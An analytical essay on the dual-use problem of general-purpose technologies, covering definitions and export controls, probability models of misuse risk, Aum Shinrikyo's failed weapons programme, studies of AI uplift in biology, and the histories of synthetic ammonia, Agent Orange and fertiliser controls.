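# Dual use of general-purpose technology: why better tools help harmful people as well as good ones

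## What do "general-purpose technology" and "dual use" mean?

A technology is dual use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Nuclear fission is the textbook example, because it is used in both power stations and bombs. A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, such as electricity or the computer. Fission has few users, and governments monitor most of them, but a general-purpose technology has users everywhere, including thieves and terrorists. Its makers can seldom improve it for one group without improving it for all.

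The flight-control program Betaflight is a small example. It keeps multi-rotor drones steady in the air, and anyone can download and alter its code for free. Hobby pilots use it, but Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, report that Ukrainian manufacturers now also use it widely in attack drones, and that the Islamic State has used commercial drones and other open-source software in its attacks for almost a decade. They add that a military use is not necessarily a misuse, which seems right, since an army defending its country and a terrorist group are doing different things. But an update that makes drones steadier helps everyone who uses the program, whatever their purpose.

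Put generally, the worry is a short argument:

1. General-purpose tools lower the cost of many tasks, whether that cost is money, time or skill.
2. Harmful projects consist largely of tasks of that kind.
3. Progress in general-purpose tools therefore lowers the cost of harmful projects.

The conclusion is only about cost. Harm may not increase, since defenders have the same tools and many people who could afford to do harm don't want to. The argument also doesn't settle whether anyone should withhold a tool. The word "largely" matters because if a project includes a chokepoint, a step that its planners cannot avoid and that few suppliers control, cheaper tools for every other step may bring them little closer to finishing. Righetti and Boulanin draw a similar contrast. In their view, nuclear and biological weapons remain limited to a few well-resourced actors such as states, while any motivated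 group can build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts.

### General-purpose technology

"General-purpose technology" is an economic term, and its meaning is more settled than that of "dual use". The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed in 1995 that a general-purpose technology has three characteristics. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them, the technology should spread to most sectors, improve over time and so keep lowering costs for its users, and stimulate invention elsewhere. Historical examples in the US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) include the steam engine, the factory system, semiconductors and the internet.

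Electricity has all three marks. It reached homes, farms and factories, it grew cheaper for decades, and it made many other inventions possible, including the computer. Computers have all three marks too. They run payrolls and power grids, each generation of chips has done more for less money, and some branches of science could not exist without them. Economists disagree about how the two compare. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that information technology did not measure up to electricity, while Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the two eras were similar. Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, who used a slightly different test, counted 24 general-purpose technologies in all of history, beginning with the domestication of plants and including the computer and biotechnology.

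Economists devised these criteria to explain growth, not harm, but each one bears on the argument about cost. Because the tool is everywhere, someone who buys it for a bad purpose looks like any other customer. Because it keeps improving, a harmful project gets cheaper every year without any effort from the person planning it. Because it leads to further inventions, some of the harmful uses involve products that its makers never imagined. The engineers who built the first petrol engines, for example, were not trying to make tanks possible.

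Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but few people call it dual use. A technology can also be dual use without being general-purpose. For example, an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily may interest vaccine designers and terrorists but few other people.

### Dual use: one term, several senses

*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), a study of the current multilateral agreement on export controls, traces how the vocabulary changed in the mid-twentieth century. "Contraband", meaning goods in transit, was replaced by "spin-off", meaning military technology that proved useful to civilian industry, and then by "dual use". The new term suited the Cold War, when CoCom, a committee of Western states, coordinated limits on exports to the communist countries from 1949. According to *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science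 and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982), CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use items. Most of the committee's work concerned the dual-use list. Wallerstein's examples of dual-use goods in American trade with the Soviet Union are computer hardware and machines for grinding ball bearings.

Righetti and Boulanin date the term much later, crediting the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a former advisory body to Congress, with coining it in the 1990s for technologies that were used to make weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful uses. That cannot be right, because the term already appears in the OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), in a passage on whether anyone can determine the military risk of selling such technology to the Eastern bloc. The later date may come from the OTA's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), which connects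 dual-use goods with weapons of mass destruction. Dual-use technology existed long before the term. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Summer 2016 Bulletin* (2016), the astrophysicist Robert Rosner gives the early example of the chemistry of fireworks in imperial China.

The law still uses "dual use" in CoCom's sense of civilian and military. The European Union's 2021 export regulation covers items, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes, along with anything useful for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, finds this definition precise but limited, because it determines which items count but doesn't explain what they have in common. Evans found that even this civilian and military sense varies between writers. Some mean military technology with civilian applications, some mean the reverse,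 and some mean anything that works in both settings. In 1987, Philip Gummett and Judith Reppy suggested that "multiple-use" might be a better term.

Biologists needed a different definition because the threats they feared mostly did not come from armies. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter observe in *Creative Uses of IT* that nuclear experts assessing dangers had states in mind, whereas scenarios in the life sciences mainly involved terrorists. When the dangerous user may be a civilian, distinguishing civilian from military use no longer identifies the danger. A 2004 report of the US National Academy of Sciences accordingly described a "dual-use dilemma" in which the same technologies serve human betterment and bioterrorism. Most discussion outside export control now uses "dual use" in this broad sense, to mean use for both good and harmful ends.

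A narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", grew out of it. The World Health Organization described this in 2020 as research that promises a clear benefit but that someone could easily misapply to do harm. The word "easily" excludes much ordinary science. Other proposals are broader. Harris, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, describes one she had worked on that covers accidents as well as deliberate harm. Accidents should be kept separate from misuse, the deliberate use of a technology to harm others, because an improvement to a tool often makes accidents rarer but can also make misuse easier.

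The broad sense also involves a moral judgement that the older sense could avoid. The cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, separates a technology's effect from its user's purpose. A gun has the same effect in anyone's hands, but society benefits when the police use it well and suffers when criminals use it. The judgement is easy in biology, because nearly everyone agrees that whoever uses a biological weapon is in the wrong. There is no such agreement about computers, because most states spy on other states' networks, and each regards its own spying as beneficial and everyone else's as harmful.

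### Does the term cover everything?

A hammer can drive nails or break a skull. If that makes it dual use, then so is nearly every solid object, and the term no longer helps tell things apart. The same problem arises when the term covers only military risk. The Office of Technology Assessment used it that way in 1979 and remarked that it meant "virtually all high technology". Hähnel similarly complains that if a potential for risk were enough to put an item on a control list, the list could extend to "knives or computers".

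One reply is to set a threshold. In a 2010 definition that Riebe and colleagues quote, the philosopher John Forge proposed that an item is dual use only if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will build it into an improvised one. Weapons must also not be its primary purpose. A hammer presumably doesn't qualify, since one person can do only so much damage with it, but somebody still has to decide what counts as sufficient. Riebe and colleagues point out that the definition also excludes technology that does harm without being part of a weapon, so it would probably not cover a program for defrauding thousands of pensioners.

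Hähnel's own reply relies on context. In his view, an item has the potential to become dual use only if it lends itself to both good and bad results and some user intends to misuse it, and the surrounding institutions help determine whether that potential is realized. (He also denies that technology is morally neutral, but that dispute matters more for makers' responsibility than for the definition.) This explains why a hammer in a workshop worries nobody, but it gives a customs officer very little guidance.

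The objection is largely right about the category, but it weakens the argument from cost much less, because that argument doesn't depend on a special class of suspect objects. It requires only that tools differ in how much they add to what a harmful person could already do (their marginal risk) and in how bad the result would be. A hammer rates low on both, and hammers have been widely available for a very long time.

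### Lin's objection

Lin applies the point about breadth to information technology as a whole. He argues that it is not dual use, because people build an enormous range of applications out of it and only some give cause for concern. He notes that pencils and walkie-talkies are also information technology and often help criminals and terrorists, yet the public worries very little about them. He also compares programming with writing, and says that if information technology is a general-purpose medium for expression, meaningful governance of it is "hard to imagine". He reserves the dual-use label for what he calls cyber weapons, programs designed to damage, disable or spy on a target's computers.

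Riebe and colleagues report this as a contrast, with information technology on one side and physics, biology and chemistry on the other. But Lin groups physics and biology with information technology, as fields too broad for the label to fit. The contrast belongs to a separate argument, which Riebe and colleagues attribute to several writers, that computing mainly serves communication and data processing and cannot kill directly on the scale of a nuclear or biological weapon. That argument is about severity, and they qualify it by noting that sabotage of critical infrastructure could kill many people.

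The pencil example makes Lin's case look stronger than it is, because pencils have almost stopped improving and the police have long since adapted to criminals who can write. They have not had time to adapt in the same way to a medium that is still improving quickly. Lin's chapter begins with criminals who use information technology for fraud and the theft of trade secrets, and with terrorists who use it to recruit and train. He also leaves open whether progress in particular areas of computing research might help people build cyber weapons. His objection therefore counts against the label and against any hope of governing a whole medium at once, but it does not refute the premises about cost.

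### Tool, capability and use

Someone who cannot govern a whole medium has to restrict something narrower, such as a tool, a capability or a use. People who call for restrictions do not always make clear which of these they mean. A tool is something people can buy, copy or download, such as a drone or a program. A capability is what a person can do with the tools and knowledge they have, such as flying a load to a chosen point. A use is what a person does with that capability on a particular occasion, such as delivering medicine or dropping a grenade.

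Righetti and Boulanin list measures that fit each of these. A developer can restrict the tool by giving it only to trusted researchers who accept its terms. It can restrict the capability by releasing a version with fewer functions or by building in a geofence, a software boundary that the drone will not cross. It can restrict the use through a licence, as Boston Dynamics does by forbidding customers to put weapons on its general-purpose robots.

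A ban on a tool burdens every honest user and leaves the capability available wherever another tool provides it. Export controls burden fewer people because they stop only buyers the authorities distrust. Caitríona McLeish, whose work on biological technology Evans summarises, distinguishes this approach from controls on all users in all contexts. Advocates of those broader controls reserve them for technologies whose misuse would be grave enough to justify them.

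Rules that restrict a capability come closer to what people fear, but they are hard to write. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have argued over how to write them for night vision. They could list the exact materials and manufacturing processes of the light sensors, or what the finished device can do, such as pick out movement at a given distance. A list of materials and processes goes out of date when someone makes the same goggles another way, while a list of functions can cover devices that nobody meant to control. In the 1970s, a US defence advisory task force led by Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, dealt with a related problem. It urged the government to shift its focus from exported products to protecting the know-how for designing and making them. Once a country has learned to build a machine, a later embargo cannot take that capability away.

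A rule against a particular use is appealing because it leaves honest users alone. But it restrains only people who obey it or expect to be caught, and the use may not be visible in time to stop it. In Lin's example from computer networks, a spy who copies files and a saboteur who destroys them can break in by the same method, and a victim who discovers the intruder usually cannot tell which it is.

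## Why does a better general tool also help people who want to do harm?

The spy and the saboteur in Lin's example do the same work until the last step. Many harmful projects share much of their work with useful ones. A fake charity needs a website, a mailing list, persuasive letters and a way to take payments, and so does a real one, so software that makes these things easier helps both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that biological weapons work and ordinary research often need the same materials and technology, which makes it hard to tell one from the other. The overlap is seldom complete, because a harmful project usually also has to stay secret, and a tool designed for ordinary customers may not help much with that.

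Tools also replace expertise. A driver with satellite navigation can cross a strange city about as well as someone who has spent years learning the streets, whether the driver is going to the airport or fleeing a bank robbery. Chan and colleagues use the term "capability uplift" for cases where an AI system lets people do complex research faster and with less expertise. Long training probably discourages misuse, because people who spend ten years learning a profession usually end up with colleagues who know them and a career to lose. Someone who gets the same ability from a tool may have neither.

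Falling prices widen access further. In a comment that Econlib (2015) quoted, the economist Dan Klein predicted that technological progress "will continue to lower the cost of destruction". DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, shows how quickly access can spread. According to Chan and colleagues, it used to take place mainly in specialised facilities, but commercial suppliers now sell it widely for uses in medicine and agriculture. Price isn't always what holds people back, though. One reader of the Econlib post replied that simple terrorist attacks were already fairly cheap but still uncommon.

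### Nielsen's dial

Knowledge can help people do good or harm even before anyone builds a tool from it. An anaesthetist who knows what dose keeps a patient safely asleep also knows what dose would be unsafe. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), a talk about artificial superintelligence, the physicist Michael Nielsen makes the general claim that deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". He develops the argument in *Which Future?* (2026).

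The later talk starts with the viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. To make these treatments work, researchers have to learn to control properties such as the rate of lethal side effects. Nielsen argues that people who understand how to improve an outcome can very often use the same understanding to make it worse. That understanding is neither good nor bad in itself, and he doubts that anyone can have the benefits without it.

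Chan and colleagues describe how researchers took an AI model for drug discovery, which was meant to avoid toxic molecules, and reversed that objective. Within hours, the model had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Someone who wanted to use the list would still have had to make one of the molecules.

Nielsen concedes in a footnote that the dial is "only a heuristic" and does not directly apply to nuclear weapons. A bomb depends on a runaway chain reaction, which can't be produced by turning up something that a power station or a transistor already does. This matters because quantum mechanics, his main historical example, led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology but also underpinned nuclear weapons. He therefore relies on a broader argument that deep understanding comes before all its applications, and that there is no reason to assume in advance that they will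 be mostly good or mostly bad. He says that which kind predominates is an empirical question about our universe.

The broader argument survives the nuclear case, but it is weaker than the dial argument. The dial implies that every benefit has a matching harm close by. The broader argument implies only that a broad science will eventually produce some of each, perhaps decades apart and with quite different obstacles. "Intrinsically" suits the first claim better than the second. Nuclear weapons also show that understanding can spread widely without the capability spreading with it. Nielsen notes that at least two people worked out plausible home-made bomb designs after the weapons designer Ted Taylor discussed the subject in a 1974 book. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, and Nielsen identifies the bottleneck as fissile material, which a small number of states control fairly well.

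### A chain of steps

A simple model shows how much such a bottleneck matters. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a 70% chance of success, independent of the others. The project's chance of success is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. If a general tool raises each step's chance to 90%, the project's chance rises to 0.9^10, or 34.9%. Each step's chance has risen by less than a third, but because the gains multiply, the project is about twelve times as likely to succeed.

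Now suppose that one of the ten steps is a chokepoint with a 0.1 probability of success, and that the tool doesn't help with it. The project can then never succeed more than 10% of the time, however easy the other steps become, which is a strong reason to guard chokepoints. But the tool still matters, because raising the probability of each of the other nine steps from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the project's chance of success nearly tenfold, from 0.4% to 3.9%.

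The political scientist John Mueller used a longer chain of obstacles to argue that terrorists are extremely unlikely to build an atomic bomb. His article *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists 20, from corrupting insiders to smuggling the finished weapon into the target country. If the terrorists have a 50% chance of overcoming each one, which he considers generous, their chance of success is less than one in a million. If they have a one in three chance at each, it is less than one in three billion.

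Those figures are reassuring, but a tool that improved every step would greatly raise the odds of completing a long chain. Raising the chance of success at each of the 20 steps from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise the overall odds from about one in a million to about one in 1,250. It's hard to think of a tool that could do this, since many of Mueller's obstacles are people, such as accomplices who might betray the plot or border officials who might prefer the reward money. Better machine tools therefore do little to weaken his argument, though anything that makes people easier to deceive would weaken it more.

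Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. A group that is good at one step tends to be good at the others, so for a given average probability of success at each step, the calculations understate the danger. Suppose half of all groups have a 0.9 probability of success at each of the ten steps and the other half have 0.5. The average at each step is still 0.7, but 17.5% of projects now succeed instead of 2.8%, almost all of them run by the more capable groups.

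The calculation also assumes that everyone gets a single attempt at each step. If a group can try each step twice, and the second try is as good as the first, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.91 and the project succeeds 38.9% of the time, which is more than the tool achieved. But second tries take patience. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) uses past plots and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate that only about 8% of the people prepared to spend a month on a biological weapon would keep going for a year. A second try also helps much less if the first failed because nobody in the group knew what they were doing.

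### Many people with access

The chain model follows one project, but cheaper and easier tools also increase the number of people who could start one. Let N be the number of people with access to some dangerous capability, and let q be the chance that any one of them causes a disaster in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 - q)^N, and the chance of at least one disaster is

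P = 1 - (1 - q)^N

If each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 0.1% a year with a thousand people and 63% with a million. The risk rises because more people have access, even though each person is no more dangerous.

The physician John Sotos applies the same formula to whole civilisations. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), he suggests that it might explain why astronomers have found no sign of anyone else in the galaxy. If E people or other actors could end their civilisation, and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, the probability of surviving y years is (1 - P)^(Ey) and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. A million people at one in a million each give a median of a little over eight months. Sotos gets the same figure for a thousand people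 at one in a thousand each, but his other examples are milder. A million people at one in a billion each give a median of about 700 years, as do ten thousand people at one in ten million each. Even then, the chance of disaster reaches 1% in the first ten years.

The risk depends only on the number of people with access to the technology, E, multiplied by the chance that each of them will misuse it. If ten times as many people gain access, each has to be ten times less likely to misuse it for the risk to stay the same. To gauge how large E might become, Sotos counted more than 1.5 million author names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, with about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He doesn't suggest that all these people could end civilisation today, and he says that far fewer are engineering organisms. For nuclear weapons he puts E at about two, the leaders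 of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known.

Sotos generalised a 2013 model by J. Cooper that had a much less alarming result. Cooper imagined ten billion people, each with a yearly chance of one in ten million of releasing an agent that kills about half of humanity, and found that the species lasted 8,000 years on average. One reason for the difference is that Sotos's model ends with the first attack, whereas people survive it in Cooper's, leaving fewer potential attackers.

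Neither model should be read as a forecast, partly because people don't act independently. Many people can acquire a motive at the same time, as when an ideology spreads. Suppose that q is two in a million in half of all years, chosen at random, and zero in the rest. The average is still one in a million, but the chance that a million people produce at least one disaster in a year falls from 63% to 43%, because the attacks are concentrated in fewer years. Sotos writes that letting P vary around its average would lower the chance of survival. That is true when P varies between individuals, but when it rises and falls for everyone together, the chance of survival goes up.

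A more serious problem is that q combines wanting to cause a disaster with being able to. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Nielsen says that groups and individuals have long tried to bring about the apocalypse, but that they are often mentally ill and not especially competent. He worries that superintelligent AI would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". If intent and competence have mostly belonged to different people, a tool that gives competence to everyone is more dangerous than one would expect from the number of new users.

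Luca Righetti's report estimates this effect by combining a chain of steps with a count of people. He considers a future AI that could coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack, with no new safeguards. He estimates that the number of people who could engineer a virus would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, largely because he assumes that the newcomers, most of whom have no doctorate in laboratory biology, are less likely to try. Without the AI, the chance works out to roughly one in 60 million a year for each person able to engineer a virus, far below the one in a million in the example above. He is very unsure of these estimates, and his 90% range for the 1.05% figure runs from 0.15% to 12.75%.

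Averages of this kind also leave out the person who acquires a skill in order to do harm. Only a lack of capability would stop such a person. Sotos mentions this case briefly. If even one person has full capability and a P of 1, the total risk is also 1, however peaceful everyone else is.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best available test case because it had the intent, a lot of money and some scientifically trained staff. It grew out of a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted the apocalypse, then decided to hasten it. Luca Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

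Most of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme comes from interviews with former members, which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the think tank CNAS. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the study's early stages, summarises the results in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He writes that the cult repeatedly released what it hoped were biological weapons between 1990 and 1993, apparently without harming anyone. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but didn't become ill. The cult did succeed in making the nerve agent sarin, and its sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

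Richard Danzig, who led the study, attributed the biological failures partly to a lack of relevant experience. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, and the cult's chief biologist had trained on viruses. Scholars call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Bleek thinks that if the cult had overcome any one of its problems, the next would probably have stopped it. In the chain model, several steps had a low probability of success, and the same lack of experience seems to have been behind many of them. The cult kept returning to biology after each failure, but persistence didn't help much because the cult never acquired the skill it was missing.

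Other difficulties had little to do with science. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The cult avoided ordinary suppliers because it feared leaving a trail. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid to follow and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know about. A better general tool might have caught some of the technical mistakes, but it is hard to see how it would have reduced the secrecy or the exaggeration.

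How much comfort to take from this is debatable. Bleek warns against generalising from one very strange group. He attributes its troubles to bungling as much as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, because most cults have useless ideas but one turns out to be dangerous.

### Can a tool teach hands-on skill?

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same difficulty well beyond Aum. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she argues that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely gives the expected results, whatever the investment. According to a summary of her work by George Mason University (2024), even thorough knowledge of civilian biology doesn't easily turn into weapons expertise, and new technologies, including AI, don't remove the barrier, because they create new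 problems that take new expertise to solve.

The second point can be tested by experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves "real uplift" for cases in which an AI system makes an untrained person competent at a complex task in practice, not just better informed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of uplift in a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

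This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, but the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. Nine people finished the sequence, four with AI and five without, which is too few for a good test of modest effects. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

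The effect is much larger on work that people can do at a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also describe an argument that the barrier of tacit knowledge is overstated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI systems can now supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and help with laboratory problems over live video and audio.

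Hands-on skill has been a chokepoint, but a less dependable one than fissile material, because a good enough teacher can pass it on. In the ten-step example, coaching that raised the chance of completing the difficult step from 10% to 50% would raise the overall chance of success from 3.9% to 19.4%.

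## What does the history of food production show?

Some weapons depend on materials that farmers buy by the tonne, unlike those that require scarce fissile material or laboratory skills that take years to learn. Farming is among the oldest general-purpose technologies, and people have long fought over food and used it as a weapon. The modern history begins with nitrogen.

### Ammonia for fields and shells

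Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, but most plants can't use it because the two atoms in each molecule are so tightly bound. In the early twentieth century, farmers got nitrogen from manure and crop rotation, and those who needed more relied heavily on nitrate mined in Chile.

In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber, working with Robert Le Rossignol, demonstrated a tabletop apparatus that made ammonia out of hydrogen and nitrogen from the air. The reaction is

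N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means that the reaction runs in both directions. High pressure favours ammonia because four molecules of gas become two, and Le Rossignol's apparatus worked at 200 atmospheres. Heat speeds up the reaction but also breaks down more of the ammonia. An iron catalyst lets the reaction run fast enough at a lower temperature, where less ammonia breaks down. Only part of the gas reacts on each pass, so the plant cools the mixture, draws off the ammonia as a liquid and recycles the remaining gas. Carl Bosch scaled up the process for the chemical company BASF, which opened the first industrial plant at Oppau in 1913.

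By a common estimate, fertiliser from the Haber-Bosch process now supports nearly half the world's population, or roughly four billion people. Fewer than that would probably have starved if Haber had failed, because people would have ploughed more land and eaten less meat, and chemists might have improved the two less efficient ways of fixing nitrogen they already had. Still, it is hard to name many inventions that have done more good.

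Chemists can also turn ammonia into nitric acid, which manufacturers need for both nitrate fertiliser and most military explosives. After war broke out in 1914, the British navy cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrate it had used to make munitions. Germany could replace those shipments because BASF had developed a process, largely for fertiliser, that made ammonia using nitrogen from the air. Historians often argue that Germany could not have kept fighting until 1918 without synthetic ammonia.

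Unlike a computer program or a scientific idea, a tonne of ammonia that goes into shells can't also go onto a field. The German government put munitions first, and farmers had less nitrogen during the war than before it, which made the wartime food shortages worse. In March 1918 Britain's Minister of Munitions approved a site at Billingham for a factory to make ammonium nitrate for munitions. The company that took over the site in 1920 used its ammonia for fertiliser instead.

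### Did a thesis on soybeans lead to Agent Orange?

Weedkillers are another farm technology that armies have used. In the early 1940s, Arthur Galston, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, looked for a chemical that would make soybeans flower sooner, because local crops often flowered too late to set seed before the first frost. As Chou recounts in *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)*, he found that low concentrations of a compound called TIBA worked, while high concentrations made the plants shed their leaves and buds and die. Two decades later, American aircraft were spraying defoliants over South Vietnam to expose communist guerrillas and destroy their food. They eventually sprayed about 73 million litres over some 15% of the country's land, and more than 60% of the spray was the mixture known as Agent Orange.

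Many accounts connect Galston's dissertation to Agent Orange. Chou writes that the dissertation led others to develop the defoliant, and the University of Illinois profile *Arthur W. Galston* (2004) describes Agent Orange as "modeled, in part," on his compound. Some popular versions go further and claim that the military turned TIBA itself into Agent Orange.

That last claim is false, and the others are probably overstated. Agent Orange was an equal mixture of two other compounds, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. Zierler's dissertation, *Inventing Ecocide* (2008), traces 2,4-D and its relatives to at least five laboratories working independently, partly because wartime secrecy hid their results from one another. William Templeman, of the British company ICI, applied for a patent in April 1941. That December, days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Chicago botanist Ezra Kraus wrote a paper for a secret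 committee on chemical and biological warfare, proposing the use of plant growth regulators to destroy Japanese rice crops and strip the cover from enemy forests. By early 1943 Kraus was running large research projects on 2,4-D. In *Arthur W. Galston Oral History Interview* (Cohen, 2002), Galston says he received his degree in June 1943. He then left to work on a substitute source of rubber.

One piece of testimony supports the usual story. According to Chou, two senior plant physiologists from Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre, told Galston that his thesis had led them to investigate 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. The thesis is unlikely to have started that work, because Kraus was already testing 2,4-D before Galston graduated and the Army's programme grew out of Kraus's. By the end of 1945, the Army's scientists had tested about a thousand substances and rated those two among the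 most effective. But the wartime programme concentrated on killing crops and did little on defoliation, so a thesis about falling leaves may have influenced the later research. That would make Galston a minor contributor to the military use of these chemicals. The journalist Linda Conner Lambeck wrote in the *Connecticut Post* that he "did not invent Agent Orange", though he told his audience that he felt responsible.

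The same growth regulator can help a plant at one dose and kill it at another, which is close to a literal case of Nielsen's dial. But someone still had to want the harmful dose, and most researchers in the field had been looking for ways to make plants grow. *Plant hormones in war and peace* (2001) describes how wartime events encouraged American physiologists to think of plant hormones as poisons. The poisons then turned out to be very useful to farmers, who could kill weeds without pulling them up by hand. According to Zierler, the world now uses more than a billion gallons of herbicides a year.

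In 1972 Galston wrote that he had once thought scientists could avoid contributing to harm by avoiding projects with destructive uses, but had come to believe that almost any finding could be put to bad use under the right social pressures. He concluded that scientists should follow their discoveries to the end and help to regulate them. Whether they have that duty depends on what makers in general are responsible for, but the corrected history supports his view about choosing topics, perhaps more strongly than he realised. Nothing about late-flowering soybeans would have alerted him to a destructive use, and the same weedkillers would have existed if he had studied something else.

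People had more influence over later decisions but were slow to use it. In September 1966 twelve plant physiologists led by Galston wrote to President Johnson, warning that the spraying could damage a whole region's ecology and that the resulting hunger would affect the weakest people first. An official replied that their concerns were unfounded. The government did not restrict 2,4,5-T until October 1969, after tests had linked it to birth defects in mice and rats. It stopped using Agent Orange the following April. In 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except around American bases.

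### Controls on fertiliser

Ammonium nitrate is a good fertiliser and also the main ingredient in many home-made bombs, including the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Fertiliser can also explode by accident. In 1921 a store of it blew up at Oppau, the site of the first Haber-Bosch plant, and killed more than 500 people. Some storage rules would make sense even if nobody had ever built a bomb from fertiliser.

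Rules against the misuse of ammonium nitrate mostly concern who can buy it. The European Union's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors (the ingredients of home-made explosives) bars members of the public from buying or possessing ammonium nitrate above a set strength. Farmers, even part-time ones, count as professional users and can still buy it, but sellers must check who they are and what they want it for. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2007 to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed detailed rules in 2011, but more than a decade later it had not put them into effect.

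It is difficult to measure how many attacks such rules prevent. Abandoned plots usually leave no record. Governments also tend to tighten controls when bombings are already common, so simply comparing places with and without controls could make the controls look useless or even harmful. The few available cases are not very encouraging. Northern Ireland restricted the stronger ammonium nitrate fertilisers in 1972, yet the IRA went on building large fertiliser bombs for two more decades, including the one that wrecked Bishopsgate in London in 1993. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, but smugglers brought it in from Pakistan, and some bomb-makers later switched to other chemicals. In Norway, Anders Breivik bought fertiliser as a farmer before his 2011 bombing in Oslo, which killed eight people.

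Reporting worked better in at least one case. In 2004 staff at a London storage depot told the police about a customer who was keeping about 600 kilograms of ammonium nitrate there. The security services were already watching the customer's group, but they learned from the call where the material was and quietly replaced it with something harmless. A court convicted five men in 2007.

These cases suggest that fertiliser controls are better at detecting people who would misuse it than at keeping it from them. Regulators cannot restrict fertiliser as tightly as governments restrict fissile material, because millions of farmers need it and someone posing as a farmer could exploit any exemption made for them. But an impostor may behave oddly, and a seller who knows the signs can report it. These controls are probably less effective against an organisation with smugglers and chemists than against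 a few amateurs who have to buy everything themselves.

### Do better harvests cause more war?

Bombs made from fertiliser account for only a small part of the world's organised violence. The food grown with fertiliser might affect violence much more, because armies have to eat. Cheap food lets a ruler maintain a larger army. But farmers who can grow more on the same land have less reason to fight over it, and men who can earn a decent living at home are more expensive to recruit. We can't tell from economic theory alone which effect is larger.

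In *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900*, Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019) used the spread of the potato to try to determine how food production affects conflict. The potato came to Europe from South America in the sixteenth century, but few Europeans grew it as a field crop before about 1700. It yields many more calories per acre than wheat, barley or rice, and it tolerates cold. Some regions suit it much better than others, so its arrival permanently raised food production by different amounts in different places.

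The researchers divided Europe, North Africa and the Near East into 274 squares, each 400 kilometres across, and counted the battles in each square in every half-century from 1401 to 1900. They then compared the change after 1700 in squares suitable for growing potatoes with the change in unsuitable squares, a method known as difference-in-differences. For example, if battles fell from four to three in suitable squares but rose from two to three in unsuitable ones, the estimated effect of potatoes would be two fewer battles, because suitable squares had one fewer than before and avoided the increase of one seen elsewhere.

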